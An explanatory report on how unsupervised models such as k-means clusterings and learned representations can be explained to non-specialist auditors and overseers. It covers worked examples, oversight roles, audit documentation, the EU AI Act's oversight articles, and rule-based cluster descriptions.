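# Explaining Unsupervised Models to Non-Specialist Auditors and Overseers of AI

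## What is an unsupervised model, and why is it hard to explain?

Unsupervised learning is a type of machine learning in which a developer fits a model to data without labels or correct answers. In supervised learning, the developer pairs each input with the right output, such as an X-ray with the label "pneumonia" or "healthy", and the model learns to reproduce the pairing. An unsupervised model gets only the X-rays. It can group, map or compress them, but it cannot get a diagnosis right or wrong because the data contain no diagnoses.

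Researchers have used unsupervised models to find new subtypes of cancer, and manufacturers use them to spot faulty products. These models also underlie many foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that developers build other systems on, as Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. The people who have to judge these systems often have no training in machine learning. A hospital's safety officer, for example, may need to know what a group of patients has in common and whether the grouping is sound, and somebody has to explain the model to them in plain terms.

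An unsupervised model usually produces one of three kinds of output. A cluster is a group of items that an algorithm puts together because they are similar by some chosen measure. A projection is a two-dimensional map of data with many dimensions. A learned representation is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an item.

### Clusters

K-means is the most used and most taught clustering method, according to Schubert (2022) in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*. The developer chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm assigns each item to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each final centre is called a centroid, and it is the average or most typical point of its cluster.

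Suppose an algorithm has to sort six bank customers into two clusters by how long they have been with the bank: 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 years. It starts with poorly chosen centres at 1 and 2. The customer at 1 year goes to the lower centre and the other five go to the upper one, which moves to their average, 7.6. The customers at 2 and 3 years are now closer to the lower centre, so they switch. The averages become 2 and 11. No customer switches in the next round, so the algorithm stops.

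The score is the sum of the squared distances between each customer and the centroid of their cluster. The low group contributes 1 + 0 + 1 and the high group the same, for a total of 4. With three clusters, the lowest possible total falls to 2.5, for instance with {1}, {2, 3} and {10, 11, 12}. Four different groupings tie at 2.5, because the algorithm can split either trio by separating its lowest or highest member.

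| Number of clusters | Lowest total squared distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 125.5 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 |

The lower total is not evidence that three clusters are better than two. As Schubert points out, placing an extra centre on any item that lacks one always reduces the total, until every item is its own cluster. Most people would say that these data contain two groups. A popular rule of thumb called the elbow method gives the same answer, by plotting the totals and choosing the number of clusters at which the steep fall levels off. But the plot looks much the same for data with no clusters in them. For example, if the data are the evenly spaced numbers 1 to 6 and the developer requests two clusters, k-means returns {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, again with a total of 4, down from 17.5 for a single cluster. K-means always returns as many clusters as the developer requested,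 whether or not the data have any gaps.

Schubert recommends older statistics that flag unclustered data if they are interpreted carefully. But even a clear gap in the data does not determine how many clusters to use. A bank that wants three tiers of loyalty bonus can reasonably use three clusters, because nothing in the six numbers rules that out.

### Projections and learned representations

Most data sets hold many input variables (recorded properties such as age) for each item, and nobody can draw a chart with forty axes. A projection reduces them to two. *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of homes for sale. Principal component analysis, a projection technique, blends all the recorded properties into two combined axes, so that similar homes tend to appear near each other, though some of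 the distances are distorted. Neither axis represents a single property such as price or floor area, and Endert and colleagues warn that controls for adjusting the blend may be too difficult for users who lack expertise in such models.

Learned representations are even further from anything a reader would recognise. A common way to produce them is with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an item and then rebuild it. Its encoder might turn an X-ray of a million pixels into a list of a hundred numbers, and its decoder then redraws the X-ray from that list alone. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the difference between the redrawn image and the original, so it needs no labels. The list is the learned representation. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) describes it as a bottleneck that lets through only the information most relevant to the rebuilding.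 *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) adds that the list should also be useful and meaningful, but in the basic design the training score measures only how closely the rebuilt item matches the original.

Each number in the list is a dimension, and it has no name. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) contrasts this with a supervised model that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. The user knows what each of those two outputs means, so they can usefully ask which input variables raised one of them. If dimension 37 of a learned representation goes up, the user doesn't know what has increased. Clustering methods often work on such lists. *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data* (Schlegel, Tavares and Seidl, 2025) surveys methods that compress records such as patients' vital signs and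 then group the compressed versions. Telling a doctor that a patient is close to a cluster's centroid may be accurate but useless, because the centroid is described by the same unnamed dimensions.

An activation is the set of numbers inside a neural network at one point while it processes an input. A feature is a pattern in activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, such as a pattern that appears whenever an image contains printed text. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes an activation as a weighted sum of many features, much as a chord is a sum of notes played at different strengths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds the condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the model's behaviour in a way that fits the concept it represents. Researchers use the term loosely, however. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability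 Claims to Generalise* (2026), they apply it to single neurons, to directions among activations and to the units of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features out of many). Many statisticians and programmers also use "feature" to mean something else, an input variable.

### What an explanation can be about

A request to explain a clustering can mean different things. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) uses a data set of adults' ages, schooling, family status and income, in which an algorithm has sorted the adults into three clusters. One reader may want to know why a particular person is in cluster 0. Another may want to know what the people in cluster 0 have in common and how they differ from everyone else. A third may ask why the algorithm formed these three clusters and not others.

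An answer to one of these questions may not answer another. Ofek's software describes cluster 0 as people aged between 16 and 35 with a moderate amount of schooling, and the description fits 92% of the members. But it doesn't explain why an unmarried woman of 41 is also a member, or why there are three clusters. The number of clusters depends on what the analyst did beforehand, which was to rescale the numbers, compress them with principal component analysis, and pick an algorithm that builds clusters by merging smaller ones.

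In their survey *Interpretable Clustering*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) distinguish explanations of a single item from explanations of a whole cluster, and *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering* (2022) makes a similar distinction. To help readers follow how an algorithm formed its groups, Hu and colleagues point to methods that use readable rules to build the clusters from the start. Many developers use other methods and describe the clusters afterwards.

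The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it matches what the model does or encodes. A description can fit all the data without being faithful, as the six bank customers show. Every customer in the low cluster has been with the bank for less than four years, but the model does not use four years as a cutoff. It assigns each customer to the nearer centroid, and the customer at 3 years is nearer to 2 than to 11. The border between the centroids lies at 6.5 years, so a new customer at 5 years would join the low cluster too.

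### No answer key

Researchers can test an explanation of a classifier, a supervised model that sorts items into known categories, by checking whether it helps people predict the correct label. For example, an explanation of a diagnostic model is informative if people who have read it identify the right diagnosis more often than people who have not. Schlegel and colleagues note that this test is unavailable for clusters, because there may be no correct grouping to predict. Researchers can still ask people to predict which cluster an item will land in, but this only tests whether they understand how the algorithm sorts items, and the sorting itself may be worthless.

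So researchers use substitutes. Some measure how well a simple model, such as a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), reproduces the cluster assignments. Others ask experts whether the explanation makes sense to them. Both methods have weaknesses. If a model splits the numbers 1 to 6 into 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, the question "is it below 3.5?" reproduces the clusters perfectly and gets a perfect score on the first measure, even though the gap between 3 and 4 is no wider than any other. And an explanation that makes sense to an expert, such as a doctor, may have little to do with what the model did.

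Developers often test a clustering method by hiding the labels in a labelled data set and checking whether the method recovers them. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, thinks they rely on this far too much. The labels may not be the only real grouping in the data, and they may not show up as clusters. For example, men and women may answer an attitude survey in much the same way. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) likewise accepts that different clusterings can count as true on the same data. Hennig does not conclude that clustering is arbitrary, because once researchers have stated what they want the clusters for, the data can still show that a grouping serves that purpose badly.

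The lack of correct answers to check against matters because a model can look right for bad reasons. Kauffmann and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP, a model that turns medical images into learned representations. It represented pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar, which seems correct, but when the team traced the similarity back to the pixels, they found that it came from text-like annotations on both images. A classifier they trained on these representations was 88.6% accurate, counting both classes equally, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the people without COVID-19 in the part of the data that came from many different sources. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have missed this, and any other classifier built on the same representations may have the same fault. The tracing needed no labels, but a person still had to recognise that the annotations were not signs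 of disease.

### The developer's choices

Because there are no labels to decide between groupings, the result depends a good deal on choices the developer makes before the algorithm runs. The first is which input variables to use. Hennig imagines a data set of students with their marks and social background. Clustering the students by science marks, humanities marks or social background will give different groups with different meanings, and no automatic technique can decide which grouping someone should want.

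The best grouping also depends on the similarity measure, and two measures can give different results without either being a mistake. Four ways of dividing the bank customers into three clusters tied when the measure was the difference in years. With ratios instead, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 10 and 20, and {1}, {2, 3} and {10, 11, 12} is the single best grouping, because 2 is double 1 while 3 is only 1.5 times 2.

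Research on depression shows how uncertain the number of clusters can be. In 2017 Drysdale and colleagues reported four biological types of depression, mainly because four clusters gave the highest value on a score of how well the data form groups. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* reports a replication in which the same score was highest with three clusters and another score was best with two. Randomly generated data could also produce values just as high.

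*Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis* (Beijers, van Loo and colleagues, 2022) tested such choices on a larger scale. The team ran 1,200 cluster analyses on 31 blood measurements from the same 688 patients with depression, varying the algorithm, the distance measure and the rule for choosing the number of clusters. Most analyses found a single cluster, meaning no subtypes. But while three of the algorithms always found a single cluster, k-means did so in only 5 of its 150 runs. Among the analyses that found two clusters, the two most common solutions agreed on the placement of just 56.8% of patients, not far above what coin-tossing would give. The pattern of results overlapped heavily with the pattern from scrambled data. On simulated data with real, well-separated clusters, the 1,200 analyses agreed much better, so the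 choices matter most when the structure is weak. A reader who sees only one analysis cannot tell whether the structure is weak or strong. Beijers and colleagues also found that in eight of 13 earlier studies, the researchers had given no specific reason for their choice of method.

### Who the explanation is for

A non-specialist is anyone without training in machine learning, even an expert in another field. A domain professional, such as a biologist or a sales manager, uses a model's output in their own field. An overseer is assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene when it poses a risk. An auditor examines a system against a standard and reports findings that others must be able to check.

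One person may fit several of these categories. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a hospital where front-line radiologists use an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans, while a senior radiologist reviews the results for errors. The senior radiologist is a domain professional, an overseer, and quite possibly a non-specialist. A system designer who watches for declining performance is also an overseer, in another layer of oversight, but is a specialist. For Gaube and colleagues, deliberate assignment to the role makes someone an overseer, and intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it.

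The senior radiologist would not usually qualify as an auditor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as systematic, independent and based on evidence, typically measured against predefined standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent third parties whose procedures are reproducible where feasible. Practice is looser. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits and audit proposals for AI as part of larger systems. More than half of the documents it reviews did not specify who the auditor was, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

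## What do auditors and overseers need that domain professionals do not?

A domain professional mostly wants to know what a cluster means for their own work. Overseers and auditors also need to know where the clustering might be wrong. One explanation can sometimes serve all of them. But an explanation written for a sales manager may well leave out what an auditor most needs, such as how many customers the description doesn't fit.

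### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an explanation that informs overseers improves oversight only if it also helps them reduce the likelihood or severity of harm.

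Oversight often falls to several people, in at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone watches individual outputs and corrects or blocks bad ones before they do damage. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns across many outputs, often over days or weeks, and can have the system retrained or redesigned. In compliance oversight, someone checks that the system meets legal and contractual obligations, and enforces them.

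One of their worked cases involves an employer that uses AI to assess recorded job interviews. The system transcribes each applicant's answers, then rates the applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100 percent. Transcription is a known weak point. Poor sound causes errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the rating.

The hiring manager, who decides whom to invite to an in-person interview, is also the real-time overseer. A warning tool shows the manager the audio quality and the rate of transcription errors, and the manager can ignore the rating and judge the applicant without it. A technician handles systemic oversight with a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures, and can stop the rating module if something is wrong at the group level. A compliance officer decides whether the problems the others report are fairness problems,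 and can also stop the module and propose a fix. When Gaube and colleagues wrote these duties down, they noticed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

Suppose the employer clusters the transcripts instead of rating them. Of the 1,000 applicants, 200 have a first language other than English. One cluster, described as "short, disjointed answers", contains 100 applicants, 60 of them from those 200. The hiring manager opens a few of its transcripts, finds that they fit the description, and has no reason to object. The technician counts across the whole data set and finds that the cluster contains 30% of the applicants with another first language and only 5% of everyone else, a gap that nobody could find in a single transcript. Someone still has to compare the transcripts with the recordings to find out whether the applicants gave disjointed answers or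 the software garbled them, and the compliance officer has to decide what the gap means legally.

The description in this example is accurate but not enough for oversight. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. A plain-language description of the cluster helps with interpretation, but it cannot make up for a missing count of first languages. To intervene, an overseer needs a workable action as well as the authority to act. A hiring manager who distrusts the clusters but has no time to read 1,000 transcripts lacks a workable action, despite having the authority to intervene.

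### How the needs compare

The table below separates overseers from auditors because their access and powers differ. Its comparison with domain professionals is inferred from studies of professionals such as biologists, police analysts and sales staff, and from separate research on oversight and auditing. An experiment that gave the same unsupervised model to professionals and to auditors or overseers would be much better evidence.

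| | Domain professional | Overseer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What does this cluster mean for my work? | Is something going wrong, and should I step in? | Does the system meet the standard, and can I show it? |
| Unit examined | Usually one case or one cluster | One case in real time, or many cases over weeks | The whole system or a defined part of it |
| Prior knowledge | Strong in the field | Strong in the field, the technology or the law, rarely in all three | Strong in audit methods, often weaker in the field |
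| Time | As much as the job allows | Often little for each case, more for trends | The length of the audit |
| Access | The output and their own records | The output, plus any logs, warnings and dashboards | Whatever the developer or the organisation using the system grants |
| Power to intervene | Can disregard a cluster in their own work | Can override an output, stop the system or call in someone who can | Usually reports findings and leaves the action to others |
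| Cost of a wrong explanation | A wasted experiment or a bad decision about a case | A fault continues, or a sound system stops | Other people rely on a false alarm or a false reassurance |

The largest practical difference may be in how each person can check an explanation. Of the six bank customers in the previous section, three have been with the bank for 1 to 3 years. A sales manager might recognise these three as people who joined through a student offer that the bank launched three years ago, which is a real check on the cluster, and a quick and easy one. An outside auditor does not know about the offer. Even if the manager mentions it, the auditor cannot simply write that the cluster made sense to the manager, because the reader of the audit cannot check that.

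Recognition is also less reliable than it feels. K-means splits the evenly spaced numbers 1 to 6 into two clusters as readily as it splits the bank customers, and a manager could probably think of an explanation for the lower cluster there too. An auditor therefore needs information that a domain professional can often do without: how the developer chose the number of clusters, what other choices would have produced, and whether the data has any gaps.

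Exceptions also matter more to an auditor than to a domain professional. Ofek's description of a cluster as people aged 16 to 35 with moderate schooling fitted 92% of its members. That is probably good enough for planning an advertising campaign. If an organisation used the same clusters to decide whom to investigate, the other 8% would face the consequences of belonging to a group whose description does not fit them. An auditor would want to know who those people are, and how many people outside the cluster fit the description but were not investigated.

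*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports interviews with four responsible-AI practitioners who had to interpret audits of generative AI. They wanted more than a summary of the failures. They also wanted to know what the audit had covered, how the auditors had arrived at each finding, and whether a successful attack would still succeed after a fix. The sample is very small and the practitioners were not looking at clusters, but being able to reproduce a result matters for clustering too. For example, k-means can return any of the four tied ways of dividing the bank customers into three clusters, depending on where its centres start. The customer at 2 years may share a cluster with the customer at 1 year in one run and with the customer at 3 years in the next. An auditor who does not record the starting centres may be unable to repeat their own finding.

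### Who audits, and what they document

Auditors who lack domain knowledge can bring in people who have it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a review of audits that treat AI as part of a larger system, selected 58 documents from 4,259. Domain experts have a significant role in 44.8% of the selected documents, developers in 46.6% and end users in 39.7%. Nearly two thirds describe joint audits in which several roles share the work. One proposal, from radiology, is for a radiologist and a data scientist to read together every case in which the AI failed.

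The arrangement makes sense, since the radiologist can tell whether an error matters and the data scientist can trace where it came from. But when an average of three roles share an audit, it is often unclear who leads it and who answers for the result. Nearly three quarters of the audits are also internal, partly because insiders are the ones with access to the data and the model. The review objects that this makes the auditor the auditee. An internal team may understand a clustering far better than any outsider, but it also has more reason to approve it.

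These percentages describe plans at least as much as practice, because 65.5% of the documents propose an approach or discuss one in the abstract rather than apply an existing one. They still indicate what researchers expect an audit to produce. Just over half (53.4%) of the audits yield quantitative measures and about a third (34.5%) yield a pass, a fail or some other category, while only 19.0% yield a summary or report. A non-specialist who has to act on an audit could easily receive a number with no explanation of where it came from. Only 6.9% of the audits examine oversight itself by assessing whether someone has clear authority over decisions.

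Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a remedy for thin documentation. An audit card is a structured record, either separate or part of a longer report, that gives readers the context they need to interpret an audit. It has six parts:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the findings will go out of date
- how they evaluated it
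- what access, time and other resources they had
- how they were chosen and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, with a summary for non-technical readers and a way to submit corrections

Throughout the card, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, to see how far existing reports fall short. They gave each item a 0 if the report left it out, a 1 if the report covered it minimally, and a 2 if the report covered it comprehensively.

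| Part of the audit card | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors are | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (selection, payment and conflicts of interest) | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports specified the auditors' access and resources. Three gave details on integrity, mostly about the people hired as a human comparison group rather than the auditors. No report stated when its findings would expire. The scores measure how completely a report covers each item, not how good the evaluation was, so a report could get full marks for review by disclosing that there was none and explaining why. The sample is also almost two years old, and the leading developers may have changed their reporting since. But the gaps are where an outsider would look for reasons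 to doubt a finding, and official guidance did little to close them. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the team examined, two required or recommended disclosing access and resources, and eight did so for integrity.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, some of whom said that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and read them only at a high level. The reports are mostly written for technical readers. Several interviewees wanted the card to set different priorities for different users, but the team left this to future research.

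An audit card for a clustering would need some entries that a card for a chatbot would not, such as the input variables, the similarity measure and the number of clusters, with a reason for each. Most of the earlier studies that Beijers and colleagues checked gave no specific reason for their choice of method. The card's expiry date also matters, because if the bank reruns k-means on next year's customers, the centroids will probably move, and a finding about this year's clusters may no longer hold for clusters with the same names.

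### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, turns some of these needs into legal duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the two lists that define these systems. Annex III covers areas of use such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Neither list depends on how a model learned, so a system that clusters job applicants using unlabelled data could qualify.

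Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, the circumstances that could affect that accuracy, the known risks and the measures for human oversight. They must also include, where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret the output and, when appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people.

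The accuracy requirement is hard to apply to unsupervised models because a clustering has no correct answers to check against. A provider could report how often two applicants land in the same cluster when the algorithm is rerun, but this measures stability, and a bad grouping can be stable. Article 13 does not specify what should replace accuracy.

*Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk must suspend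 its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs, normally for at least six months, which could help an auditor reconstruct what happened. However, none of the three articles mentions independent auditors. Under Article 13, the provider writes the instructions for the deployer, so an auditor has to get them from the deployer or another source.

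Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Article 14 does not specify well how much an overseer has to understand. They propose audits for AI companies, whose staff increasingly approve research and code that AI has written. An independent auditor would ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI, and the work would stop if they could not. Those people would need a deep understanding of the design and of how the implementation behaves, but they would not have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the industry as a whole understands.

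It seems reasonable to expect someone who oversees a clustering to be able to say which variables went in, why an item was assigned to its cluster, and what would make the result unreliable. They should not have to say what dimension 37 stands for if the developer doesn't know either.

Authorities will also have to decide how to test whether a deployer has met the oversight requirement. The options in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For the clustered job applicants, a checklist could confirm that the hiring manager had received a description of every cluster. An experiment could plant garbled transcripts among the real ones and count how many the manager catches. The experiment would come much closer to measuring what Gaube and colleagues mean by effective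 oversight.

As of December 2026, none of the three articles applies yet. Most high-risk systems were originally due to be covered from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and the Council signed on 8 July 2026, postponed that date. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028. Legal 500 notes that systems already on the market by then will generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

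The same amendment weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. But Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent to do so.

### Is role a good guide to need?

The comparison so far assumes that a person's role is a good guide to what they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is often a mistake. Some earlier frameworks group doctors and patients together as "consumers" of a medical model, although the two need very different explanations because only the doctor has medical training. Others treat detailed debugging information as meant for developers, although an auditor with much less technical training might want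 the same detail. Needs also change as people get used to a system, even if their role stays the same.

Suresh and colleagues propose describing what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience), and it can concern machine learning, the field that the data come from, or the wider social setting. Someone who has spent years being misheard because of their accent may spot a fault in a hiring system sooner than a technician does, even with no formal knowledge of machine learning. Needs range from long-term goals, such as understanding or trust, through objectives, such as complying with regulations or contesting a decision, to specific tasks, such as detecting discrimination. The same task can serve several objectives.

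The team classified 58 papers on interpretable machine learning in these terms and found that they could use the scheme to describe the people and needs in those papers consistently. This shows that the vocabulary fits the literature, but not that explanations designed with it work better than those designed around roles.

The objection is right about knowledge, and the "prior knowledge" row is the weakest part of the table above. A former recruiter who now audits hiring software may know the field better than the manager who uses it, and plenty of biologists know more about clustering than the average auditor. But some needs depend on the role, whatever the person knows. Gaube and colleagues treat roles as positions rather than types of people, so the hiring manager can be both a user and an overseer on the same afternoon. Whoever is the technician has to decide whether to stop the module,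 and needs figures for whole groups of applicants to decide, with or without a degree in statistics. Suresh and colleagues also list ensuring compliance with standards as an objective, which is roughly what an auditor does.

A reader's role is a fairly good guide to what an explanation has to contain, but a poor guide to how to word it. Suppose a hospital's senior radiologist and its compliance officer both need to know whether a model grouped certain scans together only because the same machine took them. Both need to know how many scans in the cluster came from each machine. The radiologist may also be able to confirm the problem from a few sample images, while the officer may need someone to explain why two machines would produce different-looking scans.

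## How can a cluster be described with rules, examples or words?

A description of a cluster usually gives a typical member, a list of the input variables that set the cluster apart, an if-then rule or a written name. The bank from the earlier examples could describe its low cluster as "people like this customer of two years", "similar in how long they have been with us", "less than four years with us" or "new customers". All four descriptions are accurate, but each omits different information.

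### Typical members

The simplest description of a cluster is its centroid, the average of its members, which k-means already computes. But the centroid may not resemble any real member. If half the households in a cluster have no children and half have four, the centroid has two children, which matches none of them. Developers can avoid this by showing the real member closest to the centroid.

If the algorithm clustered learned representations, the centroid is a list of unnamed numbers. Schlegel and colleagues describe methods that use the model's decoder to turn this list back into something readable, such as a typical heart-rate curve, though the curve belongs to no actual patient. Other methods look for shapelets, short stretches of a record that are characteristic of a cluster. A doctor might then learn that every record in the cluster contains one waveform and lacks another, and can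 check a patient's chart for both.

Readers can understand examples without knowing statistics. A hiring manager can read three transcripts from a cluster and see what they have in common. But examples don't show how varied the cluster is. If one cluster contains people who have been customers for 10, 11 and 12 years, and another contains people who have been customers for 1, 11 and 21 years, both have a centroid of 11 years and the 11-year customer is the most central member of each. Checking only central members is also likely to miss faults, because any items that fit the cluster badly are probably far from its centre. Someone checking a cluster should also see a few members from its edge and a few chosen at random.

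### Distinguishing input variables

With forty input variables, even a typical member of a cluster is a lot to read. In *Increasing Explainability of Clustering Results for Domain Experts by Identifying Meaningful Features*, Behringer, Hirmer and colleagues (2022) pick out the few variables that matter most for each cluster. They rescale the variables to make them comparable, then subtract each variable's variation in the whole data set from its variation inside the cluster. The variables with the most negative differences rank highest.

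When the six customers' years with the bank are rescaled so that the shortest membership is 0 and the longest is 1, the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 0.07 in the low cluster and 0.42 among all six, a difference of about −0.34. If their ages vary as much inside the cluster as among all six, the difference for age is zero, and years with the bank rank above age.

This ranking finds what a cluster's members share, which may not be what separates them from the neighbouring cluster. To find what separates them, Behringer and colleagues use a second measure, based on how far the clusters' ranges of values overlap. A single extreme item can distort this second measure because it depends on each cluster's lowest and highest values. If a cluster stands out because its members' incomes are unusually varied, the first measure will still rank income last.

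Someone also has to decide how many variables to show. Showing a fixed number, such as five, keeps the description easy to read but may include variables that mean nothing. Behringer and colleagues warn that domain experts who set their own cutoff tend to choose one that confirms what they expected. They also consider the elbow method, but Schubert's objections to it probably apply here too.

On 216 artificial data sets, the ranking approach identified the meaningful variables better than an existing method in up to 93% of cases. This comparison tested the ranking but not whether a domain expert would understand the result.

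A list of variables is most useful to an overseer when it contains something that shouldn't be there, such as the machine that took an X-ray. The list can't reveal a variable that nobody included, such as the applicants' first language in the hiring example. But an auditor can compare the cluster with the whole data set on any recorded variable, even one the algorithm didn't use.

### If-then rules

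A rule gives the reader a test to apply, such as "if the customer is under 30 and has been with the bank for less than four years, they are probably in cluster A". Ofek measures the quality of a rule in three ways:

- **Coverage** is the share of the cluster's members that the rule catches.
- **Separation error** is the share of the items caught by the rule that belong to other clusters.
- **Conciseness** is 1 divided by the number of conditions in the rule.

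Suppose cluster A has eight members, and the rule matches seven of them plus one person outside it. Its coverage is 7/8, or 87.5%. One of the eight people it matches is not in the cluster, so its separation error is 1/8, or 12.5%. It has two conditions, so its conciseness is 0.5.

The two percentages add up to 100% here only because the rule happens to catch as many people as the cluster contains. If it caught the same seven members and 21 outsiders, its coverage would still be 87.5%, but its separation error would be 75%. A reader needs both figures, and preferably the raw counts as well, because a small percentage can still mean many errors. If a rule with a separation error of 4% catches 5,000 people, it is wrong about 200 of them.

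### How Cluster-Explorer builds its rules

Ofek's software, Cluster-Explorer, writes rules for finished clusters, whichever algorithm produced them. It divides each numerical variable into ranges in several ways, so age might yield both "16 to 35" and "16 to 48". For categories such as family status, it adds negative conditions, such as "not a husband". It then lists all the conditions each person meets and searches the lists for conditions that often occur together, much as a retailer searches receipts for products that people often buy together.

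In Ofek's experiments, each rule could combine at most five conditions and had to cover at least 80% of the cluster. The software then discarded rules with a separation error above 30%, along with any rule that another matched or beat on all three measures. It used only the variables that were most useful for telling the clusters apart in small decision trees, which made it about 14 times faster with little loss of quality.

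More than one rule can remain for the same cluster. The rule from the first section, "aged between 16 and 35 with a moderate amount of schooling", covers 92% of its cluster with a separation error of 4%. A longer rule raises the upper age to 48 and adds "not a husband". It covers 370 of 373 members, including the unmarried woman of 41 whom the short rule misses. But it also covers 20 people outside the cluster, for a separation error of 20/390, or 5%. Two of them are wives in their forties, whom "not a husband" does not exclude.

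Neither rule is better on every measure, so the software keeps both. Someone who sees only the short rule will think of the cluster as young people, while someone who sees only the long one may think marriage is what matters. *Cluster-Explorer* (Tutay and Somech, 2023) describes an interface that partly solves this problem, with a slider for each of the three measures. Moving a slider brings up a different rule, and the text under each rule gives the cluster members it misses and the outsiders it includes.

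### What the user study measured

Ofek compared Cluster-Explorer with other methods on 98 clusterings, scoring each method by the average of coverage, conciseness and 1 minus the separation error. Cluster-Explorer is designed to do well on these measures, so its better score is unsurprising.

Ofek also ran a small user study on 12 of the clusterings, which came from data on wine, student evaluations and crime. Twelve participants gave 36 evaluations, rating explanations from 1 (low) to 7 (high) without knowing which method had produced them. Competing methods included SkopeRules, an open-source library that extracts rules from a large collection of decision trees, and a single decision tree fitted to the cluster labels. The centroid method used the real item closest to the cluster's average as the explanation, rather than a rule.

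| Method | Mean rating (1 to 7) | Automatic score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster-Explorer | 5.92 | 0.84 |
| SkopeRules | 3.71 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree | 3.42 | 0.58 |
| Centroid | 1.7 | Not reported |

The gap between Cluster-Explorer and the rest is large, but the study is weak evidence about non-specialists, because all the participants were computer science students or graduates who were familiar with data analysis. The comparison with centroids was also uneven, since participants saw the coverage and separation error of every rule but no such figures for the centroids. In addition, some of the data sets had many columns. The crime data have 128, and most people would find a "typical" row of that length tedious to read.

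In their comments, participants praised Cluster-Explorer for high coverage and accuracy, and criticised the decision tree for its errors. They saw those figures beside each rule, so their ratings may partly reflect the figures rather than how clear the rule was. That would also help explain why the ratings put the three rule-based methods in the same order as the automatic score.

A preference score cannot show whether the participants understood the clusters. Nobody asked them to place a new item in the right cluster or to say which members a rule would miss. A reader could easily give 7 out of 7 to a clear rule that describes a worthless group. The participants also had little chance to notice a bad clustering, because Ofek had already removed clusterings with poorly separated clusters.

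### Explaining a finished clustering can go wrong

Cluster-Explorer describes clusters that already exist. An alternative is to train an ordinary decision tree to predict each item's cluster, then read the rules off its branches. In Ofek's tests, such trees had an average separation error of 0.61.

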